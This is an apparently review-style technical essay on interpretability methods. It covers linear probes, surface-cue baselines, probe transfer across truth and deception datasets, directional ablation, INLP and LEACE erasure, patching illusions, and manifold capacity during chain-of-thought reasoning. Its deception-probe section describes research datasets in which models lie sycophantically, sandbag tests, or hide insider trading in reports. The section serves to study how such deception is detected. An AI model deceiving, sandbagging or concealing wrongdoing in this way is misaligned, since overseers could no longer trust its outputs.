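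They argue that r can't reflect superficial wording, because it separates the classes across subjects, answer formats and languages. But word problems contain numbers in every language and are usually longer than factual questions, so a direction for numbers or length could pass the same test. In LLaMA3-8B, the position of MMLU-Pro questions along r had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's scores. But GPT-4o rated the questions rather than how LLaMA processed them, so a cue in the text could also produce this correlation.

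Interventions provide better evidence. Adding a multiple of r to LLaMA3-8B's hidden states raised accuracy on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro from 24.2% to 33.5%, and on GSM8K from 49.0% to 53.1%. Subtracting it raised accuracy on the recall part from 41.1% to 48.3%. The direction therefore affects the answers, but Hong and colleagues tuned the size of the multiple on validation questions. Tuning a random direction the same way would show how much of the gain is specific to r.

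The intervention raised accuracy from zero to 21% on 184 questions whose position along r disagreed with GPT-4o's score. This result is weaker than it sounds because they had selected only questions that the model got wrong, so accuracy couldn't have fallen.

### Comparing a probe with a surface classifier

The reasoning result would be easier to judge with a surface-cue baseline, a classifier trained only on superficial features of the text such as its length.

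*Excess Separability* builds a full procedure around this idea for detecting benchmark contamination. A probe tries to separate suspect test items, which the model may have seen in training, from reference items that it hasn't seen. The surface classifier gets character sequences, simple counts such as length and punctuation, averaged token embeddings, and the probabilities that an unrelated model assigns to the text. The excess is

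excess at layer ℓ = probe accuracy at layer ℓ − surface classifier's accuracy

Testing whether the largest excess over all layers is above what chance would produce can falsely indicate contamination when the surface classifier has too many inputs. In simulations without contamination, the test's false positive rate was 3% with 96 inputs and 99% with 1,200. With more inputs to fit on the same examples, the surface classifier became less accurate, which made the probe look better by comparison.

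The final procedure reports the probe's excess accuracy over the surface classifier, but tests how the probe's accuracy changes with depth. The test multiplies each layer's accuracy by a weight and adds the results to get a contrast, using weights that sum to zero. For example, with weights of −1, 0 and 1, accuracies of 55%, 60% and 65% give a contrast of 10 points. Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from each layer's would not change the contrast, because it is the same at every layer and the weights sum to zero.

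Deeper layers can also make surface differences easier or harder to read. To correct for this, the procedure splits some of the reference items into two groups that differ on the surface about as much as the real sets do. The model has seen neither group, so any change in accuracy with depth must come from surface differences. The procedure subtracts this change, the placebo contrast, from the real contrast, then compares the result with contrasts computed with shuffled labels.

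| Sets compared | Surface classifier's accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text from before and after a cutoff date | 0.855–0.856 | No verdict, because the sets differ too much |
| Training and validation text from the Pile | 0.490–0.521 | No contamination detected |
| PIQA questions inserted into training and questions left out | 0.508–0.515 | No contamination detected |

The Wikipedia sets come from WikiMIA, a common benchmark for this task. A classifier can largely solve WikiMIA without access to the model. On the Wikipedia text, the placebo's accuracy varied by up to 29 points between layers.

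The PIQA comparison has the cleanest design, because the questions inserted into the training data were chosen at random. The procedure may be good at avoiding false alarms, but it detected no contamination even when the training data contained 50 copies of each inserted question.

A more basic limit of surface baselines is that they can't establish whether a probe has found the intended property. The words "build a bomb" are a surface feature, but they are also what makes a request harmful, so a probe may have found the intended property even if a surface classifier performs just as well. A probe that beats the baseline may still be using a cue that the baseline leaves out.

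### Truth probes on new kinds of lie

Researchers can test a probe on new datasets without first listing the cues it might use. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained truth probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They tested each probe on the kinds it wasn't trained on, on existing deception datasets and on two new ones.

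One new dataset covers sycophantic lying. The model answers a science question, then gets the question again with a biography of an expert who prefers a particular answer. If the model switches to the expert's answer, the response counts as a lie. This label is debatable, since deferring to an expert isn't necessarily lying. In the "expectation-inverted" dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements count as lies and false ones don't.

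Held-out AUROC within each dataset was above 0.95, and probes trained on one of the five kinds of statement transferred well to the others, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. The score on the inverted dataset fits neither a probe that tracks the literal truth of each statement, which would score close to 0, nor one that detects departures from what the user asked for, which would score close to 1.

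Chat training seems to contribute to the failure on sycophancy. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

Ying and colleagues could account for nearly all the variation in transfer by comparing probe weights with a modified cosine similarity:

similarity = wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ × w_bᵀΣw_b)

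Here wₐ and w_b are the weights of probes trained on datasets A and B, and Σ is the covariance of the hidden states in the test set, B. Coordinates that barely vary have little effect on the measure. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 100 and another 0.01, and the probes' weights are (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.98, which would make them look like opposites. The modified version is +0.98, because both outputs depend almost entirely on the first coordinate.

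The modified measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. The 98% is less surprising given that the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' outputs on B. Since the probe trained on B is nearly perfect there, any probe that agrees with it must also do well. Computing the measure also requires labels from B to train the second probe, so it can't predict transfer to an unlabelled dataset.

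Deception probes show a similar gap. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues tested probes on Gemma 2 9B with ten deception datasets. On nine of the datasets, probes trained on part of the data scored at least 0.993 on the rest. A standard probe, trained on simple facts with instructions to be honest or deceptive, averaged 0.689 across the ten. On one dataset it scored 0.374, which means it ranked honest answers above deceptive ones more often than not.

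Choosing the best of many instruction pairs for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. That figure is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose the pairs by their scores on the test data. A single probe chosen on separate validation examples averaged 0.721.

### A general direction, or a sum of special ones

Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all their datasets together, and it did well on every one. They conclude that a general truth direction exists, but that probes trained on a single dataset fail to find it.

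A sum of dataset-specific directions would produce the same result. Suppose truth shifts the hidden states along one axis in dataset A and along a perpendicular axis in dataset B. A probe whose weights are the sum of the two directions separates true from false statements in both datasets, but it does no better than guessing on dataset C, where truth lies along a third perpendicular axis. Retraining the joint probe with each dataset left out in turn, and testing it on the omitted dataset, would distinguish these explanations.

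Some directions work for only one dataset. After removing the shared directions from the hidden states, Ying and colleagues could still train probes that were accurate on one dataset and near chance on the others. They also intervened on Llama 8B with both types of direction, using 1,024 factual questions. On average, the dataset-specific directions raised the log-odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by 0.05, while the general direction lowered them by 0.07. The effects are small, but Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of dataset-specific ones, and that only the dataset-specific ones influence the model's answers.

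### Persona coordinates

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) looked for shared directions without using the deception datasets. They had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. Every persona answered the same ten questions, for example what to include in a project handover when past problems reflect badly on its writer.

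They averaged the layer-14 hidden states over each persona's answers to get one vector per persona, subtracted the average across all personas, and computed the principal components. The first component separated deceptive personas from honest ones, although the calculation didn't use those labels. They did the same for sycophancy, with five sycophantic personas and five blunt or critical ones.

For the transfer tests, they projected each hidden state onto the first three components and trained a logistic probe on the resulting three coordinates. They trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on another, using five datasets for deception and five for sycophancy.

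The three-number probes did better than probes on the full hidden states for most pairs of different datasets, with the largest gains where transfer had been poor. They sometimes did worse when the training and test data came from the same dataset. The sycophancy datasets formed two groups. Probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them, and using the persona components improved transfer between the groups. Combining components from deceptive and sycophantic personas also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

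The overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison because some test sets are tiny. The smallest has 22 examples, on which the AUROC of a probe that guesses at random would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.13.

### Less capacity, or fewer cues?

The persona components could help because a probe with three inputs has much less capacity to memorise, and because the components may leave out cues specific to one dataset.

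The probe does have less capacity to memorise labels. It has four free weights, including the constant, and Mahadik and Skapars chose its inputs without using the datasets' labels, so Cover's theorem applies in full. Even on the smallest training set, of 84 examples, the probe has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of perfectly fitting random labels.

All the personas answered the same questions, so topic and question format barely differ between the persona vectors and can't dominate their principal components. Cues from the personas' own style, such as a critic's bluntness, could remain.

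Researchers can separate the two effects by keeping the number of inputs fixed and changing which inputs the probe gets. Yoo and Skapars (2026) come close to this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on 231 role-playing answers from Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on other kinds of deception, including deliberate underperformance on tests ("sandbagging") and a trader's reports that may hide insider trading. They computed 100 principal components from the role-playing data and compared ways of choosing among them.

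| Probe | AUROC, insider-trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing data, all coordinates | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-playing data, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-playing data, about 15 components chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

For the second row, Yoo and Skapars gave GPT-5 mini the examples at both ends of each component, and it described the contrast and rated how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that got the highest rating twice. This selection used no data from the new datasets.

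As a control, they trained a probe on the 19 components with the most variance. It had the same number of weights and could separate the same number of labellings, but it did much worse on both datasets, so low capacity alone can't explain the gain. The components to which an ordinary role-playing probe gave the most weight also transferred poorly, which suggests that the probe relied on cues specific to the role-playing data.

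The components that do transfer may still be cues. GPT-5 mini described one of them as a contrast between denying or deflecting and giving details, and noted that honest people also deny things. Liars in both the role-playing and insider-trading data may tend to deny things, and a denial detector would then transfer between those datasets but fail on honest denials.

These experiments used one model and one training dataset, and they don't show that capacity has no effect. Researchers could isolate its effect by keeping the 19 components and adding 500 columns of random noise. The probe could then fit any labelling of the 231 examples but would have no new cues, so any drop in transfer would be due to capacity alone. Comparing two kinds of extra training data would also help separate the explanations. More role-playing examples would make memorising harder but leave that dataset's cues in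 place, whereas the same number of examples from several other datasets would also weaken any cue that the datasets don't share.

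## Removing what the probe reads: ablation in state-tracking models

A probe that does well on every dataset may still read something the model never uses. To test for use, researchers usually remove what the probe reads from the hidden state and let the model carry on. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the new state is

h′ = h − (h · w)w

The number h · w is the state's position along the probe's direction, and the subtraction sets it to zero without changing the perpendicular directions. The later layers then compute an answer from h′. People often read a large fall in accuracy as evidence that the model needs the property, and no fall as evidence that it doesn't.

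This ablation removes a direction found by the probe from the model's hidden states, which changes the model's own computation. Switching off the halting probe's inputs changed only what the probe received, so it showed which inputs the probe relies on.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives a typical example. Removing one direction at every layer cut derailed responses from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data, and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed responses, respectively. The behaviour is therefore sensitive to the chosen direction. We can't conclude that it depends on the property the probe reads without knowing whether the ablation removed that property from the hidden state.

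### Refitting the probe

Yuhang Jiang tested that assumption in *Refit the Probe*, using tasks in which a model has to keep track of a changing state. In the parity task, the model reads 0s and 1s and reports after each digit whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In permutation composition, each token either swaps two of three objects or rotates all three, and the model reports which of the six possible orders the objects are now in. In the bracket task, it reports how many brackets are open, up to ten.

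Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer model with 128-coordinate hidden states: a transformer, two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU) and two versions of Mamba, which carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models with 768-coordinate hidden states, Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, and a larger Pythia for the bracket task. Each probe's target was the label its model was trained to output.

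After ablating the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered states. In 58 of 60 runs of the small models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's, so the ablation had disabled the original probe without making the property harder to read. Both exceptions were Mamba models on parity.

Jiang explains this with a state that holds a label y twice, h = (y, y), and a probe that reads only the first coordinate. The ablation leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y. Accuracy after the ablation therefore doesn't show how the model would do without y. It collapses if the model's later layers read the first coordinate, even though y is still in the state, and doesn't change if they read the second, even though the model depends on y completely.

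Projecting out a linear probe's direction can leave the feature readable if the hidden state holds two copies of it with different noise. Suppose each copy is a label y, which is 0 or 1, plus independent noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in one copy and 0.15 in the other. The best linear probe weights the copies 9 to 1, and after its direction is projected out, a new probe still gets about 99.8% of the labels right. If the copies were identical, a regularised probe would weight them equally, and projecting out its direction would set both to zero.

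The argument weakens conclusions drawn from a zero drop more than those drawn from a large one. If removing w hurts the model's performance and removing random directions doesn't, the model uses some information along w, though that information could be about a different property that shares the direction.

Both kinds of result occurred in the small models. On brackets, removing one direction cost about a third of the accuracy, while on parity and permutations it cost at most 4.9%. (An appendix gives losses of 19% and 32% for Mamba and the transformer on parity, which is hard to reconcile with that maximum.)

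### Removing every direction a probe can find

A more thorough method comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, who wanted to remove gender from word vectors. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project its direction out of every state.
3. Train a new probe on the projected states. Nothing remains along the old direction, so the new one is perpendicular to it.
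4. Project out the new direction too, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.

After k directions, the state is

h′ = h − (h · w₁)w₁ − … − (h · w_k)w_k

With more than two classes, a probe has several directions, and a round can remove all of them at once.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this erasure inside a running model and measured the change in its predictions. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions, because any large removal does damage. If a state varies equally in all directions, removing any 100 of 128 takes away 78% of its variance. Only damage beyond what the random removal causes is evidence that the model uses the property.

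The model was BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. The table shows its accuracy at predicting words from its last layer. This accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
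| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe identified phrase starts with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but erasing that information did not harm the model. Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure, though the study covered only six properties. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because erasing them meant removing 738 of 768 directions, which leaves very little of the state.

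### When to stop erasing

Elazar and colleagues stopped when the latest probe's accuracy on a separate development set was within one percentage point of the most-common-class baseline. Held-out accuracy is essential when the states have more coordinates than examples, because a probe can then fit even random labels perfectly.

Suppose a researcher has 500 statements, hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, and labels assigned by coin toss. There is nothing to erase, and a held-out test would show this before any direction was deleted. Training accuracy, however, can stay perfect as long as the projected states remain in general position and the probe has at least 500 weights. A researcher who kept deleting directions until training accuracy fell could remove about 3,600 of them, which would probably wreck the model whatever the labels meant.

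Training accuracy can also fall before the feature has been removed. The weights of some probes, including support vector machines, are weighted sums of the training states. If the training set is one true and one false statement, such a probe's direction runs from one state to the other, and projecting it out makes the two states identical. No new probe can then separate them, even if a truth feature remains in the states of all other statements. Larger training sets can cause a milder version of this problem, and a probe retrained on the same examples may then also do badly on held-out ones.

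The safest check is therefore to train and test a new probe on examples that were not used to choose the directions. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used fresh probes in this way on video models. The problem is less serious for Jiang's small models, which had 128 coordinates and, in the bracket task, 64,000 training positions.

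### What erasure cost the models

Jiang ran INLP on the small models, with a limit of 100 directions, and on Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, with a limit of 256. The losses are relative to what the model could lose:

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

A loss of 1 means the model does no better than guessing. The table gives averages over four runs, measured at the first layer where the property was close to its most readable.

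| Task and model | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss after erasure | Loss after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small transformer | 96 | 0.656 (0.5) | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, small Mamba | 72 | 0.512 (0.5) | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Permutations, small transformer | 96 | 0.194 (0.167) | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Brackets, small transformer | 100 | 0.314 (0.091) | 0.932 | 0.586 |
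| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 | 0.538 (0.5) | 0.713 | 0.024 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 | 0.635 (0.5) | 0.886 | 0.013 |
| Brackets, Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.420 (0.091) | 0.918 | 0.418 |
| Brackets, Mamba-130M | 256 | 0.492 (0.091) | 0.713 | 0.103 |

On parity, erasing a larger subspace leads to the opposite conclusion from ablating a single direction. Removing one direction reduced Pythia-160M's accuracy above chance by at most 3.6% and Mamba-130M's by 0.02%. Erasing the larger subspace reduced it by 71% and 89%, respectively, while erasing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. Mamba's 0.02% drop was weak evidence anyway, because the model's states varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one.

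The bracket results need more careful interpretation because removing 100 random directions from a 128-coordinate state does a lot of damage. With 32 directions removed, the comparison is much clearer for the small transformer, which lost 0.829 after erasure and 0.038 after random removal. The LSTM lost 0.571 after erasure and 0.281 after random removal.

Most erasures in the pretrained models were incomplete. Only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before the limit, so Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds. The losses also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

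A bigger limitation is that the erased property was the answer itself. For parity, Jiang erased it at or near the last layer in both pretrained models. Only normalisation and the output layer follow the last layer, so making the answer linearly unreadable there should cause failure almost by definition. The result is good evidence that single-direction ablation had missed something, but weaker evidence about how the model computes parity. The small transformer's bracket result is more informative because the erasure was at the first of its four layers.

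In one parity run of the small Mamba, erasure removed only 23 directions and a new probe then scored 0.514, yet the model performed as well as before. The answer may have remained in a nonlinear form, such as the length of the state vector. A linear probe can't read length, but normalisation can turn it into a difference along a fixed direction, as it did in the small truth-tracking transformers described earlier.

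### Readable layers and fragile layers

Jiang also removed each layer's own probe direction in turn. For Mamba-130M on brackets, the loss peaked at 46.3% at layer 19 and fell to 0.67% at layer 23, the last layer, where the probe was most accurate (99.0%). For Pythia-160M, the loss peaked at layer 7 and probe accuracy peaked at layer 11. For Pythia-410M, the loss peaked at layer 9 and probe accuracy at layer 22.

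The two measurements differ because probe accuracy depends on how clearly a state encodes the bracket count, while the loss depends on how much the remaining layers rely on one direction. If later layers add more copies of the count, the count becomes easier to read and each copy matters less. Jiang doesn't show that this happens, but another experiment is consistent with it. Copying the state at one position in layer 22 of Mamba from one input to another recovered 98% of the difference in the answer's score. That state nearly determines the answer, even though the model hardly depends on the probe's direction in the final layers.

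Some of the reported gap comes from how Jiang chose the most readable layer. Pythia-160M's probe was close to its best from layer 6 onwards. When Jiang instead chose the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the best, the chosen layer ranged from 6 to 10 across runs, a range that includes layer 7. The collapse in Mamba's last few layers doesn't depend on this choice.

### Removing too much

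INLP often removes more than it needs to. Jin and colleagues show this with two independent standard normal variables, S and N. The label is positive when S is above zero and doesn't depend on N. If the state is (S, N), INLP removes the first coordinate and stops.

Now let the state be (S + N, N), which contains the same information. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first and recovers S. Projecting out that direction leaves only the sum of the two coordinates, S + 2N, which still predicts the label about 65% of the time, so INLP needs a second round, which also destroys N. Replacing (S + N, N) with (N, N) would have removed S in a single edit and kept N. The number of rounds depends on the coordinates and the procedure, so it doesn't measure how many dimensions the model uses for a property.

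*LEACE* (2023) shows that linear erasure is complete, meaning no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, if and only if every class has the same average state. Equal averages are enough because a linear probe's average output for a class equals its output on that class's average state, so every class gets the same average output. For a convex loss, such as the one in logistic regression, replacing the probe's varying outputs with their average never raises the expected loss, so a constant guess does at least as well.

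Making the averages of K classes equal requires removing at most K − 1 directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection based on class averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed other words less. The LEACE method makes the smallest change that equalises the averages. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and a new probe still did better than always guessing the most common class. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the apparent location of a property can depend on the erasure method.

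Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT study. Erasing the 45 part-of-speech tags with INLP cut word accuracy from 94.1% to 14.6%, but removing the same number of random directions cut it to 4.9%. By the original study's standard, the INLP result is therefore not evidence that BERT uses the tags. Mean projection, which removes one direction per class, lowered accuracy to 65.4%, and LEACE lowered it to 71.0%. In the random controls for these two methods, accuracy stayed near 94%. BERT seems to use part of speech, but erasing it lowers accuracy by closer to 25 percentage points than to 80.

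Erasure can also remove a different property that correlates with the target, and a random control can't detect this. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that probes tend to use such correlated features, so erasing the features a probe uses can damage information the researcher meant to keep. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the correct tags back to BERT and retraining its output step. Accuracy returned to 97% for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing the relations had also removed other information.

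### What linear erasure leaves behind

INLP, mean projection and LEACE remove only what a linear probe can read. In the word-vector experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. A transformer's later layers are also nonlinear, so a model may keep working after a complete linear erasure by using a nonlinear encoding of the property.

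This may have happened in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023), which studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer to each example depended on exactly two features. Erasing both from one model's final representation changed its accuracy from 79.8% to 80.1%. Erasing the correct answer itself lowered that model's accuracy by only 1.6 points, although it lowered another model's by 16.5.

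Even if the models used some unknown shortcut instead of the two features, that wouldn't explain why erasing the answer had so little effect. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removed too small a part of a very large representation. Their random controls didn't help, because removing a few random directions never had any effect. They recommend also trying the reverse experiment, which keeps only the directions the probes found.

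### An effect through a dormant pathway

Single-direction ablation can fail to remove a property the model uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes the opposite failure, in which an intervention changes the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The paper studies patching, which replaces a hidden state's position along a direction with the position from another input.

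Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first coordinate varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third determines the output. We can patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third coordinate. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch fully succeeds because the difference in the first coordinate between the two inputs makes the second coordinate nonzero.

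Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go to a store, John hands something to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". They trained a direction in one MLP layer so that patching it would make the model prefer the other name. Patching this direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. If the direction had carried the signal by itself, removing that part should have made little difference.

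Researchers dispute whether this counts as an illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition also covers explanations most people would accept. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the three-coordinate network's coordinates can make the suspect direction look like the genuine one.

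Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general explanation. For small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output the opposite way. Training a direction to have the largest effect favours such parts. In one small language model, a direction trained this way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, so they recommend comparing the effect of any learned direction with that of patching the whole state at the same place.

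## Measuring separability without training a probe: Boolean reasoning

Erasure and ordinary probing both start from a trained probe, so their results depend on how the researcher trained it. Manifold capacity measures linear separability without choosing a particular boundary. Cover counted separable labellings, whereas manifold capacity uses the real labels and measures the smallest number of random dimensions needed to separate the classes.

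### From Cover's points to clouds of points

Cover's count ignores how close a boundary comes to the points it separates. In 1988 the British physicist Elizabeth Gardner took that distance into account. She calculated what fraction of all possible weight vectors separates a set of random points with a margin of at least κ. Gardner's capacity α is the number of points per weight at which that fraction falls to zero:

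1/α(κ) = E[(κ + Z)₊²]

Here Z is a standard normal variable, and the subscript plus again sets negative values to zero. Without a margin (κ = 0), the formula gives Cover's two points per weight. If κ is 1, every point must be at least as far from the boundary as a random point typically is from a random boundary, and the capacity falls to 0.52 points per weight.

*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) replaces the points with manifolds, which are clouds of neural responses to the same object, such as a dog seen from different angles. The boundary has to put each whole cloud on one side. If a cloud extends without limit in D directions, the boundary must run parallel to all of them, which uses up D weights. The capacity is then 2/(1 + 2D) clouds per weight. If the clouds shrink to single points, the capacity returns to 2. For D = 10,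 the capacity for real clouds lies between 0.095 and 2.

### Counting the dimensions that real classes need

Chung and colleagues assumed random labels and randomly oriented clouds. Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, dropped both assumptions so that they could apply the measure to recorded brain activity. For two classes of hidden states, their definition works as follows:

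1. Project all the states onto n randomly chosen directions.
2. Check whether a flat boundary through the origin separates the two classes.
3. Repeat this for many random choices and many values of n. N* is the smallest n that works at least half the time.

The capacity is 2/N*, so a high capacity means that a few random dimensions are enough.

A formula makes the search unnecessary. Multiply each state by its label, +1 or −1, so that a separating boundary must have all the signed states on its positive side. The sums of signed states with non-negative coefficients form a cone, V. Then draw a random Gaussian vector t, find the nearest point to it in the cone, Π(t), and average the squared length of that point over many draws:

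N* = E‖Π(t)‖²

If V were a flat subspace with k dimensions, this average would be k, so the formula measures how many dimensions the cone effectively fills. The weight vectors that separate the classes form another cone, which fills the remaining 4,096 − N* dimensions. A random n-dimensional subspace usually meets this second cone when their dimensions add up to more than 4,096, which happens when n exceeds N*. Similarly, two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space meet in a line because 2 + 2 is more than 3.

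The baseline capacity for 256 unstructured points is about 0.016. Random points in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each signed point supplies its own coordinate of the cone. The nearest point to t keeps the positive coordinates of t and sets the others to zero. Each coordinate contributes 1/2 to N* on average, so N* is 128 and the capacity is 2/128. Cover's theorem gives the same answer, since 256 is the separation capacity of 128 weights. At the other extreme, if all the signed states pointed in the same direction, N* would be 1/2 and the capacity 4.

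### A pulse before each answer

*Emergent Manifold Separability During Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Polo, Chun and Chung, 2026) uses this formula to follow a model through a chain of thought. The researchers wrote 256 Boolean expressions similar to "((True and False) or (True xor True))" but five levels deep. Each expression has 31 operations, or nodes, and half of the expressions evaluate to true.

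The main model was Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, an open model from Mistral with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates in each hidden state. The prompt made it evaluate the nodes in a fixed order and write three lines for each: a header, the logic and the result. The model got the final answer right for 254 expressions and every node right for 251. Without a chain of thought, its accuracy was about 60%, not much better than guessing.

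For each node, Polo and colleagues split the 256 hidden states at a given token into those where the node's correct value was true and those where it was false. They used only formatting tokens that come before the model writes the value, such as the end of "Result:", so the states couldn't be separable merely because the model had read the answer in its own text.

At layer 20, a node's capacity rose sharply just before the model wrote its value, then fell back to about the baseline. It rose again, but less, when the model used the node to compute its parent. The first rise began in layers 13 to 15 while the model was writing the header and logic lines, and spread to all layers at "Result:".

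Some of this separation is unavoidable, because at "Result:" the model is about to write "True" or "False" and its last layers have to distinguish them. The early rise in the middle layers and the second rise at the parent are more informative.

The second rise might also have a simple explanation, since the model normally repeats the child's value in the parent's logic line. Polo and colleagues tested this by having the model omit the children's values from that line, and then by having it replace the whole logic expression with asterisks. The children's capacity still rose. However, a parent's value is often correlated with its children's, as with an "and" node, which can be true only if both children are. The children's states could therefore become easier to separate partly because the model is computing the parent. Measuring the child's capacity only among expressions where the parent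 has the same value would control for this.

### Other models and plain English

The same two rises appeared in two other models on the Boolean task. They also appeared in a second task, in which a model decides whether a person meets criteria for age, income, credit score and savings. The seven items in this task form a tree of four criteria, two groups that combine them, and a final decision. In the free-form version, the model wrote its reasoning in ordinary sentences, with only a short label at the start of each line.

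| Task and model | All items right (of 256) | Final answer right (of 256) |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean, Ministral 3 8B | 251 | 254 |
| Boolean, Qwen2.5-14B | 242 | 248 |
| Boolean, gpt-oss-20b | 170 | 200 |
| Eligibility, Ministral 3 8B | 256 | 256 |
| Eligibility, free-form, Ministral 3 8B | 197 | 213 |
| Eligibility, free-form, Qwen2.5-7B | 111 | 166 |

The pattern therefore doesn't depend on one model or on a rigid template. The eligibility task is still artificial, though, and has the same logical structure as the Boolean expressions. The weaker runs are also harder to interpret, because when a model computes a wrong value, the correct label no longer matches that value, which tends to lower the capacity.

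### Why the probe stays accurate when capacity falls

Polo and colleagues also trained linear probes on the same states. A support vector machine's test accuracy rose along with the capacity, but it stayed above 90% while the model worked on the next two nodes, even though the capacity was by then close to its baseline. Logistic regression gave a similar result.

They interpret the gap by taking an accurate probe to show that the information is still somewhere in the state, and a high capacity to show that the model has arranged it for use. They suggest that the model rotates each finished result out of its working space.

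A feature that simply becomes weaker would produce the same gap. Suppose 256 states have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of their 4,096 coordinates, and a feature moves the two classes apart along one direction. The table compares N* with the accuracy of a probe that uses the difference between the class averages of 204 training states.

| Distance between classes | Probe accuracy on new states | N* | Capacity |
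|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 128 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 79% | 119 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 95% | 110 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 100 | 0.020 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 56 | 0.036 |

At a distance of 6, the probe is 95% accurate although the capacity is only about 16% above its baseline. The probe can use all 4,096 coordinates, but a projection onto 110 random directions keeps under 3% of the feature's squared length, while the noise in each remaining direction is as large as before. Capacity thus depends on a feature's size relative to everything else in the state, much like the reverse predictivity that Kutluozen and colleagues measured in image models.

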